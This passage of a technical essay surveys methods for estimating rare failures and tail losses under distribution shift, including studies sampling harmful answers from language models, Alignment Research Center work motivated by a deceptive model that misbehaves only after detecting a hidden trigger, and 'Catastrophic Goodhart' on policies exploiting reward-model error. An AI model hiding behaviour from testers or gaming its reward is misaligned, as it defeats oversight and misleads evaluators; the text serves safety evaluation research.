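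| Faulty sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.00008 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Everything else | the rest | 0 | 0 | about 50% |

A wet-floor case has a weight of about 0.0002, and every other case has a weight of 2. In a typical set of 1,000 tests, the robot fails about 100 times, always on wet floors. The estimated failure rate is 0.00002, with a 95% interval from about 0.000016 to 0.000024. The true rate across all cases is 0.0001, five times the estimate and far outside the interval. The estimate is excellent for wet floors alone, where direct counting would need about 5.6 million cases to be as precise.

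About 96% of such test sets contain no sensor failure. Nearly all the others contain one, and its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 0.002, which is 20 times the true value. As with heavy-tailed losses, the estimator is unbiased, but its estimates are usually too low. The earlier checks on the weights would not reveal the problem, because the weights average about 1 and all the observed failures have the same small weight.

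The roughly 500 tests from normal conditions contained no failures, so the rate of failures other than those on wet floors is below about 0.6%. This more cautious bound is 300 times the estimate. Lowering it to 0.002% would take about 150,000 normal cases, and more tests on wet floors would not help. Aiming tests at known failures reduces the number of tests needed to measure them, but not the number needed to rule out unknown failures.

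In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025), Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues ran climate simulations in parallel, repeatedly copied the ones that seemed to be heading for a heat wave, dropped others, and corrected the probabilities for this selection. The standard rule instead copies simulations that are already hot. Its estimates for week-long heat waves over France and the US Midwest levelled off beyond events expected about once in 100 years, "falsely suggesting an upper limit on heat wave intensity".

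Lancelin and colleagues then used forecasts from an AI weather model to choose which simulations to copy. Estimates from only 400 simulations agreed with those from a reference set of 50,000. The AI model estimated probabilities poorly when it simulated heat waves by itself, but it ranked the simulations well enough to guide the choice of which to copy. The reference set was feasible only because this climate model takes little compute to run. Without that set, the levelling off could have been mistaken for a physical limit.

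### Rare harmful answers from language models

A language model's answers to the same query vary, so one safe answer proves little. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. They compared a single answer, built from the model's most likely next word or word fragment at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. An automatic judge identified the harmful answers.

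| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling revealed a difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that the single-answer test could not detect. The last column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers was flagged as harmful, so a high percentage does not mean that most answers were harmful. Judging errors also add up over this many answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would still appear to give a harmful answer to about 63% of requests. The judge's error rate was probably lower than that, since it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B.

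Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues therefore drew answers from a less safe variant of each model and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. Variants that differ more from the original tend to give more harmful answers but also make the weights more uneven, so the least safe variant is not necessarily the best one. The estimates generally matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. 500 samples were enough to estimate the probability of harmful answers that occur around once in 10,000.

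This comparison is less informative about the rarest failures because it excludes requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. If the true probability of a harmful answer is one in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 direct samples contain none and the request is excluded. Otherwise, the direct estimate is at least one in 10,000, ten times the true probability. Even when the true probability is one in 1,000, the direct estimate is based on only about ten harmful answers, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

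Rewording a request could greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used another language model to write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, without trying to bypass the tested models' safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.00000013 to 0.28 with the riskiest rewording. If users were equally likely to use each of the 26 wordings, the average risk would be at least 0.01, more than 80,000 times the risk of the original. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the risk users will face.

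These examples show the highest of 25 estimates, which tends to exaggerate the change. However, direct sampling confirmed that the wordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. The very low estimates for the original wordings are harder to trust. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero with the original wording and 0.14 with one rewording. An estimate of zero means that the sample contained no harmful answer, even though it came from the less safe variant. The original model might still give one.

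The method needs access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. They propose extending it to conversations by multiplying the weights across turns. This could make the weights extremely uneven, as with the two agents whose logs became incomparable over 50 or 100 steps. Researchers can also use the estimates to make forecasts for unseen queries.

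### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

Importance sampling cannot give a positive estimate until it finds a failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If testers do not think to include signs of that year in the inputs, their search may never trigger the behaviour. Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is trying to calculate the probability of such failures from the network itself, without first finding an input that causes one.

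The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes an approach called layer-by-layer activation modelling. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network computes. The method starts with a distribution of inputs and approximates the resulting distribution of first-layer activations, for example by a normal distribution with the same means and covariances. It then works out how the next layer transforms this distribution, approximates the result, and repeats the process for each remaining layer. The last layers are a second network that detects catastrophic actions, so the final distribution gives an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

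Suppose the detector responds only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active in 1% of cases. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which no sampling method could measure directly. But if the same circumstances activate all 20, the probability could be as high as 1%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed relationships between features.

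The assumed shape of the tail matters here too, as it does when extrapolating from test results. An activation more than five standard deviations above its mean is roughly 2,300 times as likely under a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom as under a normal distribution with the same variance.

The Alignment Research Center considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed each activation. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the next layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two answers agree. They always will, but if h is too complex to model, the method treats the answers as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. Modelling all layers together could reveal the repeated calculation. However, a joint model may include combinations of activations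 that no input can produce, and it would be badly wrong about a network that checks its own consistency.

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested both approaches on language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often an input from a specified distribution would make a particular token (a word or part of a word) the model's top choice. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate.

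### Progress on untrained networks

Results improved when the researchers turned to a simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center, studies multilayer perceptrons (basic neural networks) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method tracks the means and covariances of the activations through the network, as well as higher-order cumulants, which describe departures from a normal distribution.

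For networks with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, ordinary sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes about n/ε² if ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while most of their experiments use the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.

They also estimated the probability θ that an internal value exceeds 3. With N samples, direct counting has a relative error of about 1/√(Nθ), so guessing zero is more accurate once θ falls below 1/N. For a probability of one in 570,000, direct counting would have a relative error of about 1,000% with the computation needed for 5,695 samples, while the new method's error was below 30% with the same computation. The new method outperformed all the alternatives they tested until probabilities were nearly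 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

These networks had four hidden layers of 256 units each. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method estimated average outputs less accurately than sampling did with the same number of arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that the current programs often take longer to run than sampling, even when they use fewer operations. A more basic limitation is that the method assumes random weights. Training can create relationships between activations that make a few higher-order terms very important, and the method cannot yet identify which ones to track.

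The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for improving the algorithms. According to the announcement, the methods break down in deeper networks, and trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models". AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units each and closed to submissions on 17 October 2026.

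### Sampling inside trained language models

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same trained models and rare tokens as Wu and Hilton. Their method samples activations instead of text, drawing them from a distribution fitted to the model's final activations. In each round, it keeps the draws that come closest to producing the target token, replaces the others with copies of these, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below that round's cutoff for closeness. If one draw in ten survives each round and the token appears after six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

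Importance sampling over text often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. The best earlier method based on activations avoided this by splitting each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combined every such part with every remainder, turning 1,000 observed activations into a million artificial ones. This treats the two components as independent, and its estimates were usually too high. Parulekar and Liu's method had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

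Which method is better depends on how heavily the score penalizes underestimates. The new method did best for all three model sizes when the penalties for a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate were equal. Wu and Hilton had used the score r − log r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. Under this score, the penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and only 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, so the older activation method did best. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, which Wu and Hilton avoided by adjusting all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator would not have those probabilities in practice. The adjustment may partly explain why importance sampling looked better in their results.

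Parulekar and Liu's method still depends on the assumed shape of the tail. They used Student t distributions because normal distributions did much worse in early trials, and they traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. Comparisons for the rarest tokens are also uncertain because the reference probabilities come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times.

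### The inputs still have to come from somewhere

Even a perfect calculation from a network's internals gives the failure probability for only one specified distribution of inputs. In an appendix on distribution shift, the Alignment Research Center warns that this probability may be a poor guide to how often a system will fail in practice. One suggestion is to add noise to the training inputs so that the distribution covers more possibilities, though this may also fill it with unrealistic inputs. Another is to estimate the probability that a testing team's process for inventing dangerous inputs will produce a failure, even if it has not produced one yet.

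Neither approach would catch a deceptive system that waits for a clue its testers do not know about or cannot create. The Alignment Research Center hopes to understand future inputs as well as the system does, so that the estimate also includes anything the system knows about its opportunities to cause harm. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes this aim but does not provide a method for achieving it.

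The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) proposes learning the distribution of real inputs from samples while analysing the network through its internals. The reasoning is that training may have shaped the network to look safe, whereas users' questions have not been arranged to deceive anyone. For example, if inputs follow a normal distribution with a known variance, an evaluator can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the network's average output, which is more accurate than averaging the outputs for those samples. For rare failures, however, the result would again depend on an assumed tail, in this case the tail of the input distribution. According to the article, the organisation has spent very little time on real inputs so far.

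## Bounding performance over a set of possible shifts

Reweighting, deliberate sampling and calculation from a network's internals all need a description of the cases that the system will meet. If nobody can give one, an evaluator can describe a whole set of possible target distributions instead, and find the highest mean loss that any of them would produce:

sup { E_Q[ℓ] : Q in U }.

Distributionally robust evaluation bounds the mean loss in use by the supremum (sup), or smallest upper bound, of the mean loss over an ambiguity set U. This set usually contains every distribution within some distance ρ of the source distribution P. If the true target distribution belongs to U, the mean loss in use cannot exceed the bound. A small set may leave out the true target, but enlarging it may raise the bound too high to be useful. With heavy-tailed losses, even a very small set can give an infinite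 bound.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

One natural ambiguity set needs no formula for distance. Suppose a new customer's cases will resemble an unknown subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction β of the source cases. Even if the subpopulation includes every source case of a given kind, that kind can be at most 1/β times as common in it as in the source, so the importance weights never exceed 1/β. The mean loss is largest when the fraction β of cases with the highest losses get a weight of 1/β and the rest get zero. The bound is therefore the average loss over that fraction, which is the expected shortfall.

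For Pareto losses with a tail index of 1.5 and a mean of 1, this bound is β^(−2/3). It is 1.6 for subpopulations that make up at least half of the cases, 4.6 for at least a tenth and 21.5 for at least a hundredth. The bound is finite whenever the source mean is finite, because weights with an upper limit cannot lower the tail index.

Sorting cases by their observed losses can make the bound too pessimistic. If a classifier makes random mistakes on 10% of cases, the worst tenth of cases consists entirely of mistakes, even though no recognisable group has an error rate above 10%. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore choose the worst subpopulation by its expected loss given certain variables, and can hold the distribution of other variables fixed.

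One test of this method used a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and data on 10,000 patients from one hospital. The test kept demographics and the sepsis rate fixed but let laboratory test orders vary. Doctors ordered the laboratory test for 11% of patients at this hospital and for 23% at another hospital with similar patients. In the first hospital's data, the worst 39% of cases also had a test rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on them was close to its actual accuracy at the other hospital. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and accuracy is not heavy-tailed. Smaller subpopulations also need much more data, because the standard error can grow in proportion to 1/β, where β is the subpopulation's share of the data.

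### Robustness as control of tail losses

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, limit an average power of the importance weights instead of their maximum. For some k above 1, their set contains every Q whose weights w satisfy E_P[f(w)] ≤ ρ, where

f(w) = (w^k − kw + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)).

At k = 2, f(w) is half the squared difference between w and 1. As k falls to 1, the average becomes the KL divergence. The highest mean loss over the set equals

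min over η of { c·(E_P[max(ℓ − η, 0)^(k*)])^(1/k*) + η },

with k* = k/(k − 1) and c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k).

Only losses above the threshold η count in the expectation, and the power k* gives the largest losses extra weight. Protecting a system against every shift in the set therefore means controlling its tail losses under P. With k* = 1 and c = 1/β, the formula gives the expected shortfall. With k = 2, non-negative losses and a small ρ, it gives the mean plus √(2ρ) standard deviations.

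If the losses have a power-law tail, the bound is finite only when the tail index is above k*. For a tail index of 1.5, k must be above 3. As k approaches 1, the divergence approaches the KL divergence and k* grows without limit, so the KL bound is infinite for any tail index.

This protection requires more training data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that when k* is above 2, the worst-case loss of a model trained on n cases approaches the best achievable value at a rate of about n^(−1/k*), and that no training method has a better rate in general. At k = 1.5, where k* = 3, reducing the gap to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many cases. The protection can also worsen average performance. In one simulation, ordinary training gave the lowest mean loss when the test data matched the training data, while training with k = 1.5 gave the lowest under large shifts.

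### How small a shift would do too much damage

Few people have a sense of what a KL divergence of 0.1 means for a hospital or a warehouse. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, therefore reverse the question. The user names a mean loss y that would be intolerable, and the evaluator finds the smallest shift that would cause it. They call the size of this shift the system's stability:

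I(y) = inf { KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[ℓ] ≥ y } = sup over λ of { λy − log E_P[e^(λℓ)] }.

For exponential losses with a mean of 1, the stability is y − 1 − log y. A shift that doubles the mean has a KL divergence of at least 0.31, and one that raises it tenfold has a divergence of at least 6.7.

In one example from Namkoong and colleagues, two models that predicted whether people would use healthcare had almost the same average accuracy on data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. Namkoong and colleagues report that the designs with the highest stability kept performing well under a range of real and simulated shifts.

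However, stability against a large deterioration is hard to estimate. For losses with a tail like the one in the exponential example, the estimation error with n cases shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) at y = 2, but only as n^(−1/y) for larger y. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many cases at y = 2 and 10 billion times as many at y = 10. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no other estimator can improve on these rates in general.

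For power-law losses, E_P[e^(λℓ)] is infinite for every positive λ, so the stability is zero at every y. This means an arbitrarily small KL shift can raise the mean to any level. An evaluator can easily miss this because the stability estimated from a finite sample can be positive. If the evaluator treats a typical sample of 1,000 losses from the Pareto example as the source distribution, the estimated stability against a doubling of the mean may be as high as 0.07. With a million losses, the estimate is still positive but at most about 0.001.

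### Why every KL ball has an infinite worst case

To see what goes wrong, suppose the loss X under the source distribution P is Pareto with tail index a, measured in multiples of its minimum, so that Pr(X > t) = t^(−a). Form a new distribution Q by drawing a case from P with probability 1 − ε and, with probability ε, from the source cases with losses above t.

The distribution of source cases above t has a weight of t^a on each of them, so its KL divergence from P is log(t^a) = a·log t. Because KL divergence is convex, a mixture with a share ε of this distribution has a divergence of at most ε·a·log t. Setting

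ε = δ/(a·log t)

therefore keeps KL(Q‖P) at δ or less. But the moved probability now produces losses of at least t, which raises the mean by at least

ε·(t − E_P[X]) ≈ δt/(a·log t).

This grows without limit as t increases, while the KL divergence never exceeds δ. The worst-case mean is therefore infinite over every KL ball, however small its radius.

With an exponential loss of mean 1, Pr(X > t) is e^(−t), so the divergence of the cases above t is t instead of a·log t, and the same budget allows only ε = δ/t. Losses above t average t + 1, which is t more than the original mean, so the shift raises the mean by εt = δ. This increase is the same for every threshold because ε shrinks in proportion as t grows.

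The table compares the two for δ = 0.01. The Pareto losses have an index of 1.5 and a mean of 1. Since their minimum is 1/3, log t becomes log 3t.

| Threshold t | Pareto: probability moved | Pareto: rise in mean | Exponential: probability moved | Exponential: rise in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12% | 0.35 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.065% | 19 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.045% | 1,340 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

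Other shifts raise the mean of the exponential losses more, but by the stability formula, none with a KL divergence of 0.01 or less can raise it above 1.15. For the Pareto losses, an upper limit of one million would make the worst-case mean finite, but it would still be more than 300 times the original mean.

KL balls also leave out some ordinary shifts. In the earlier example where the index of the whole distribution falls to 1.2, about 13% of target losses are lower than any source loss. These low losses, not the dangerous tail, make the KL divergence infinite, so no KL ball contains this target. In the stricter example, where only the worst 1% of losses change, the KL divergence is just 0.0003 even though the mean rises by 22%.

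The difficulty disappears when outcomes are non-negative rewards and the worst case is the lowest mean, because no shift can push the mean below zero. If rewards follow the same Pareto distribution, no distribution within a KL divergence of 0.01 has a mean below 0.73. In *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026) cite earlier work by two of them that uses a KL set this way. The resulting estimate has an exponentially small chance of exceeding the true mean, and less bias than any other estimate with the same guarantee.

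### Rényi divergence limits the tail

Blanchet and Murthy replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order r, for r above 1:

D_r(Q‖P) = (1/(r − 1))·log E_P[w^r].

It approaches the KL divergence as r falls to 1. Raising the weights to the power r makes very large weights expensive. If an adversary moves probability ε to losses above t, those cases get a weight of about ε·t^a, so they add about

t^(−a)·(ε·t^a)^r = ε^r·t^(a(r−1))

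to E_P[w^r]. To keep this below a constant, ε must shrink at least as fast as t^(−a(r−1)/r).

Blanchet and Murthy's theorem describes the worst-case tail, which is the highest probability, for each t, that any distribution in the set gives to losses above t. If the source has a tail index of a, the worst-case tail has an index of a(r − 1)/r, so an index of 3 falls to 1.5 when r = 2. The radius changes the height of the worst-case tail but not its index.

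The worst-case mean is finite if a(r − 1)/r is above 1, where a is the loss's tail index and r is the order of the set. A Pareto loss with a = 3, a minimum of 1 and a mean of 1.5 has a worst-case mean of only 1.59 over a set of order 2 and radius 0.01. If a = 1.5, the order must be above 3 for the worst-case mean to be finite. It must also be below 5 if the set is to include a fall in the index from 1.5 to 1.2. An order of 4 meets both conditions and gives a worst-case index of 1.125.

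The worst-case tail over a set of distributions can be heavier than the tail of any single distribution in the set. For exponential losses, the construction above shows that the highest tail in a KL ball falls off only about as fast as 1/t, which would suggest an infinite mean. But reaching that bound at any one threshold takes the adversary's whole budget, so no single distribution reaches it at every threshold, and the worst-case mean is finite. Blanchet and Murthy overlook this in one proposition, which states that a KL ball around a distribution with an exponential tail contains a distribution with a tail of order 1/t. Their proof constructs a distribution with a tail of order 1/(t·log² t), which has a finite mean.

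For a power-law source, a distribution with an infinite mean can be constructed inside every KL ball. Its tail falls off no faster than 1/log³ x, so raising the loss threshold from a thousand to a million divides the probability of exceeding it by only about 8.

### Wasserstein sets

KL and Rényi divergences compare probabilities case by case and do not account for how far apart two losses are. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. A set of shifts defined by it can therefore include targets with losses that are impossible under the source, as in the example where the tail index of the whole distribution falls to 1.2.

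Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, define the distance between x and y as |x^s − y^s|, for some s of at least 1. Moving probability ε from ordinary losses to a large loss t adds about ε·t^s to the Wasserstein distance, so a radius of δ allows an ε of about δ/t^s. They prove that the worst-case tail index is s for any source index above s. If s is below 2, sources with indices of 2 and 20 therefore get the same worst-case index, and most of the information in the data about the tail is lost.

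With s = 1, the worst-case mean is the source mean plus δ. The expected shortfall can rise by more, because an adversary can add δ/β to every loss in the worst fraction β with a total shift of δ, and δ/β grows quickly as β shrinks. The table uses δ = 0.01 and losses with a mean of 1.

| Worst fraction β | Pareto: source | Pareto: worst case | Exponential: source | Exponential: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
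| 1 in 100 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 464 | 564 | 10.2 | 110 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 20,000 | 14.8 | 10,015 |

Deo (2025) proves a general version of this pattern in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*. As β shrinks, Wasserstein sets inflate the expected shortfall of a power-law loss to a higher power of its true value, and the inflation is worse for lighter tails. Sets that limit an average power of the weights also inflate the expected shortfall of heavy-tailed losses to a higher power, but for light tails Deo's lower bound on the inflation is only a constant factor.

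### Convex tails and tail-calibrated sets

Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, define the set of possible shifts by the shape of the tail rather than by a distance between distributions. They assume that the density of losses is convex beyond some threshold, as it is for normal, exponential and Pareto distributions if the threshold is high enough. The evaluator estimates the density at the threshold, its slope there, and the probability of a loss above the threshold, then looks for the worst convex tail that fits all three estimates.

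The worst tail consists of at most three straight segments. It either ends at a finite loss or has a last segment that can stretch without limit, carrying some of the probability towards infinity. The method therefore works only for quantities with an upper limit. Lam and Mottet's example is an insurance contract that pays the part of a fire loss above 50 million Danish kroner, up to 150 million. Only seven of 2,156 recorded losses were above 50 million.

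Even for a probability, the bound can be very loose. In the Pareto example with a threshold of 7.2, 1% of cases exceed the threshold. The steepest convex decline accounts for 0.3% of cases, and the other 0.7% can lie anywhere further out. The upper bound on the chance of a loss above 1,000 is therefore 0.7%, while the true chance is about 0.0006%. Lam and Mottet accept that their bounds can be too pessimistic and recommend the method mainly for small samples.

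Deo instead proposes restricting the set. The method starts from a tail level β₀ that still has enough data, such as the worst 1%, and extrapolates from there to build the distribution at the centre of the set. It then measures distance with a function of the weights that grows faster than any power. This excludes every distribution with a lower tail index than the centre.

Deo proves that for light tails the ratio of the worst-case expected shortfall to the true one approaches 1 as β shrinks. The result for power-law tails is weaker, because only the ratio of their logarithms approaches 1. If the true value is a million, a 5% error in its logarithm puts the estimate off by a factor of two. Deo also reports that in experiments with simulated data, fire losses and share returns, the bounds were much less inflated than those from standard sets and did not understate the risk.

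These results assume that the future tail has the same index as the past one. A tail-calibrated set protects against errors in the fitted curve, but no radius makes it large enough to include a fall in the tail index from 1.5 to 1.2. Rényi sets allow for such a fall but give a higher bound. Evaluators have good reason to prefer Deo's sets if they worry mainly about estimation error, but not if they expect new users or new hazards.

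### Who sets the size of the set

Blanchet and Murthy choose both the order r and the radius from data. They fit an extreme value distribution and choose r so that the worst-case shape parameter matches the upper end of the confidence interval for the fitted shape parameter. They then use the estimated divergence between the data and the fitted distribution as the radius.

They applied this to 48 years of rainfall records from south-west England. The fitted curve put the daily rainfall that occurs about once in 100 years at 98.6 mm, with a margin of error of 17.7 mm. The worst case over an order-2 set with a radius of 0.05 was about 132 mm. A different tail model had given 106.3 mm with a margin of 40.7 mm, so its upper limit of 147 mm was higher than the supposed worst case.

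Birghila and colleagues used a similar procedure for Danish fire claims. They estimated a tail index of 2.03 and chose a divergence of order 2.86, which gives a worst-case index of 1.32. The resulting bound was only slightly above the ordinary confidence interval, as was the bound from a Wasserstein set with s = 1.5. They took this as a sign that the fitted curve was good. They could not choose s from the data, but the bounds changed little when they varied it.

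Sampling error alone can justify some reduction in the tail index. Gösgens and colleagues point out that overestimating the index is the dangerous mistake, because it makes extreme losses look too rare. They multiply the Hill estimate by 1 − θ. With 100 Pareto losses above the threshold and θ = 0.2, the result still has about a 2% chance of being too high. A Rényi set of order r multiplies the index by 1 − 1/r, so order 5 gives the same 20% reduction.

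But all these procedures measure uncertainty about the source distribution. A hundred years of perfect data from one hospital would shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing but would not show how another hospital differs. For that, the evaluator needs evidence about actual shifts. Subbaswamy and colleagues had the other hospital's test rate, which they used to choose the size of subpopulation to examine.

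Duchi and Namkoong suggest using differences within the available data as a substitute. One of their methods divides the training data into five groups by outcome, holds back a fifth of each, and picks the order and radius whose model does best on its worst held-back group. Another uses a small extra dataset from a subpopulation known to be difficult. They consider the right choice in general an open question.

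Expert knowledge can also set a limit on the tail. In one of Blanchet and Murthy's simulations, 2,000 losses came from a heavy-tailed distribution with a gap between 5 and 55. At most settings, standard methods greatly underestimated the 99.9% quantile, and even their confidence intervals did not contain it. Blanchet and Murthy assumed only that the mean was finite, which kept the worst-case tail index at 1, and their bound was above the true quantile at every setting. For extreme losses, such a judgement about the tail matters more than the radius, because the radius does not affect the tail index.

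### A KL penalty and heavy-tailed reward error

Developers of language models use KL divergence for a related purpose in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to earn high rewards. To keep the language model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model, they usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. Here P is the distribution of the original model's answers and Q is the distribution of the trained model's answers.

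*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty may not help. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of an answer and X is the reward model's error. A policy is a rule for choosing outputs, here a version of the language model. If the reward of the original model's answers has a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with a mean reward above M and a KL divergence from the original model below ε. The paper's definition of a heavy tail covers more than power laws, including log-normal distributions.

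The proof uses the same method as the derivation above. The policy assigns a total probability of c/t to answers with rewards above t and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. As t grows, the mean reward rises by about c or more, while the KL divergence approaches zero. Since c can be any number, the mean reward can be arbitrarily high.

If V has a light tail, a KL divergence near zero keeps V's mean close to its original value, so nearly all of the extra reward is error and the trained model is no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. They think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing.

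Lighter tails make the penalty more effective. If usefulness V and error X are independent and normal with equal variances, half of every increase in mean reward is an increase in usefulness, and weakening the penalty keeps making the model more useful. Kwa and colleagues state a version of this result for all light tails, but it fails for an exponential error. If X is exponential with mean 1 and V is standard normal, the optimal mean reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens towards a critical value, while the mean of V never rises above 1.

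It also matters whether errors are independent of usefulness. Earlier experiments found that training too hard against a reward model makes answers worse, even though reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because errors and usefulness are related, so that the most overrated answers also tend to be bad.

To see which kind of tail occurs in practice, they examined two open reward models. The smaller model's rewards for random strings of text looked roughly normal. So did the rewards from the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, for 16,000 texts written by a language model, but its rewards for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. The original model was extremely unlikely to write the search's best result, so using that text 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 while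 raising the mean reward by less than 0.03.

This is decent evidence that these models had no easily reached heavy tail, but weak evidence about the far tail. Suppose a group of answers has a total probability of one in a billion under the original model. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.15, yet a sample of 16,000 answers from the original model would almost certainly contain none. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts. They also think future reward models may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common elsewhere.

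Penalizing the order-2 Rényi divergence instead could limit how far errors inflate the reward without improving the answers. If the reward has finite variance, a divergence of D allows its mean to rise by at most √(e^D − 1) standard deviations, or about 0.1 at D = 0.01.

Developers could also put an upper and a lower limit on the reward, which removes the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues note that this works when extreme rewards are mostly error. For a stock-trading agent, however, the true reward is profit, which is itself heavy-tailed, and with these limits the agent would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

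## Which performance criterion to use

An evaluator who picks a performance criterion decides how much extreme losses should count. Suppose system A loses 1 on every case. System B loses 1,000 on one case in 1,000, at random, and 0.5 on the rest.

| Criterion | A | B | B is better if it fails on fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | 1 | 0.5 | 1 case in 2 |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 100 |
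| Mean loss | 1 | 1.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 1 | 100 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1,000 | (must never fail) |
| Chance of losing 1,000 at least once in 1,000 uses | 0 | 63% | (must never fail) |

A small shift can reverse the ranking by the mean. If B's failure rate fell from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the two means would be almost equal, and any further fall would put B ahead. The KL divergence of that shift is only about 0.00015.

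Tests of ordinary size cannot reliably rank the two systems by average loss either. In a test of 500 cases, B has a 61% chance of no failures, which gives an average loss of 0.5. One failure raises the average to 2.5, so no test of this size gives a result near the true mean of 1.5. With 12,000 cases, the averages would rank the two systems correctly about 95% of the time.

### The mean

The case for the mean is that losses add up. Over a million uses, losses total 1 million for A and about 1.5 million for B, with a standard deviation of only about 32,000. Someone who bears all these losses and can absorb them should choose A.

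Someone who will use the system only 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure and losing 50 with B instead of 100 with A. A more serious problem is that a loss of 1,000 may do far more than 1,000 times the harm of a loss of 1, for example if it bankrupts a company. The mean can account for this if one averages harm instead of money, as in expected utility. If bankruptcy counts as 5,000, B's mean harm is 5.5, but this result depends on the value chosen for bankruptcy. The approach also fails if the mean harm is infinite. The mean suits insurers and operators of large fleets, who pool many losses and would survive the worst of them.

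### The median and other quantiles

The median describes what a typical user will experience, and 500 cases are plenty to estimate it for B. Higher quantiles make sense when every loss beyond some limit has the same consequence, such as when a delivery is worthless after a deadline, whether it arrives an hour or a week late.

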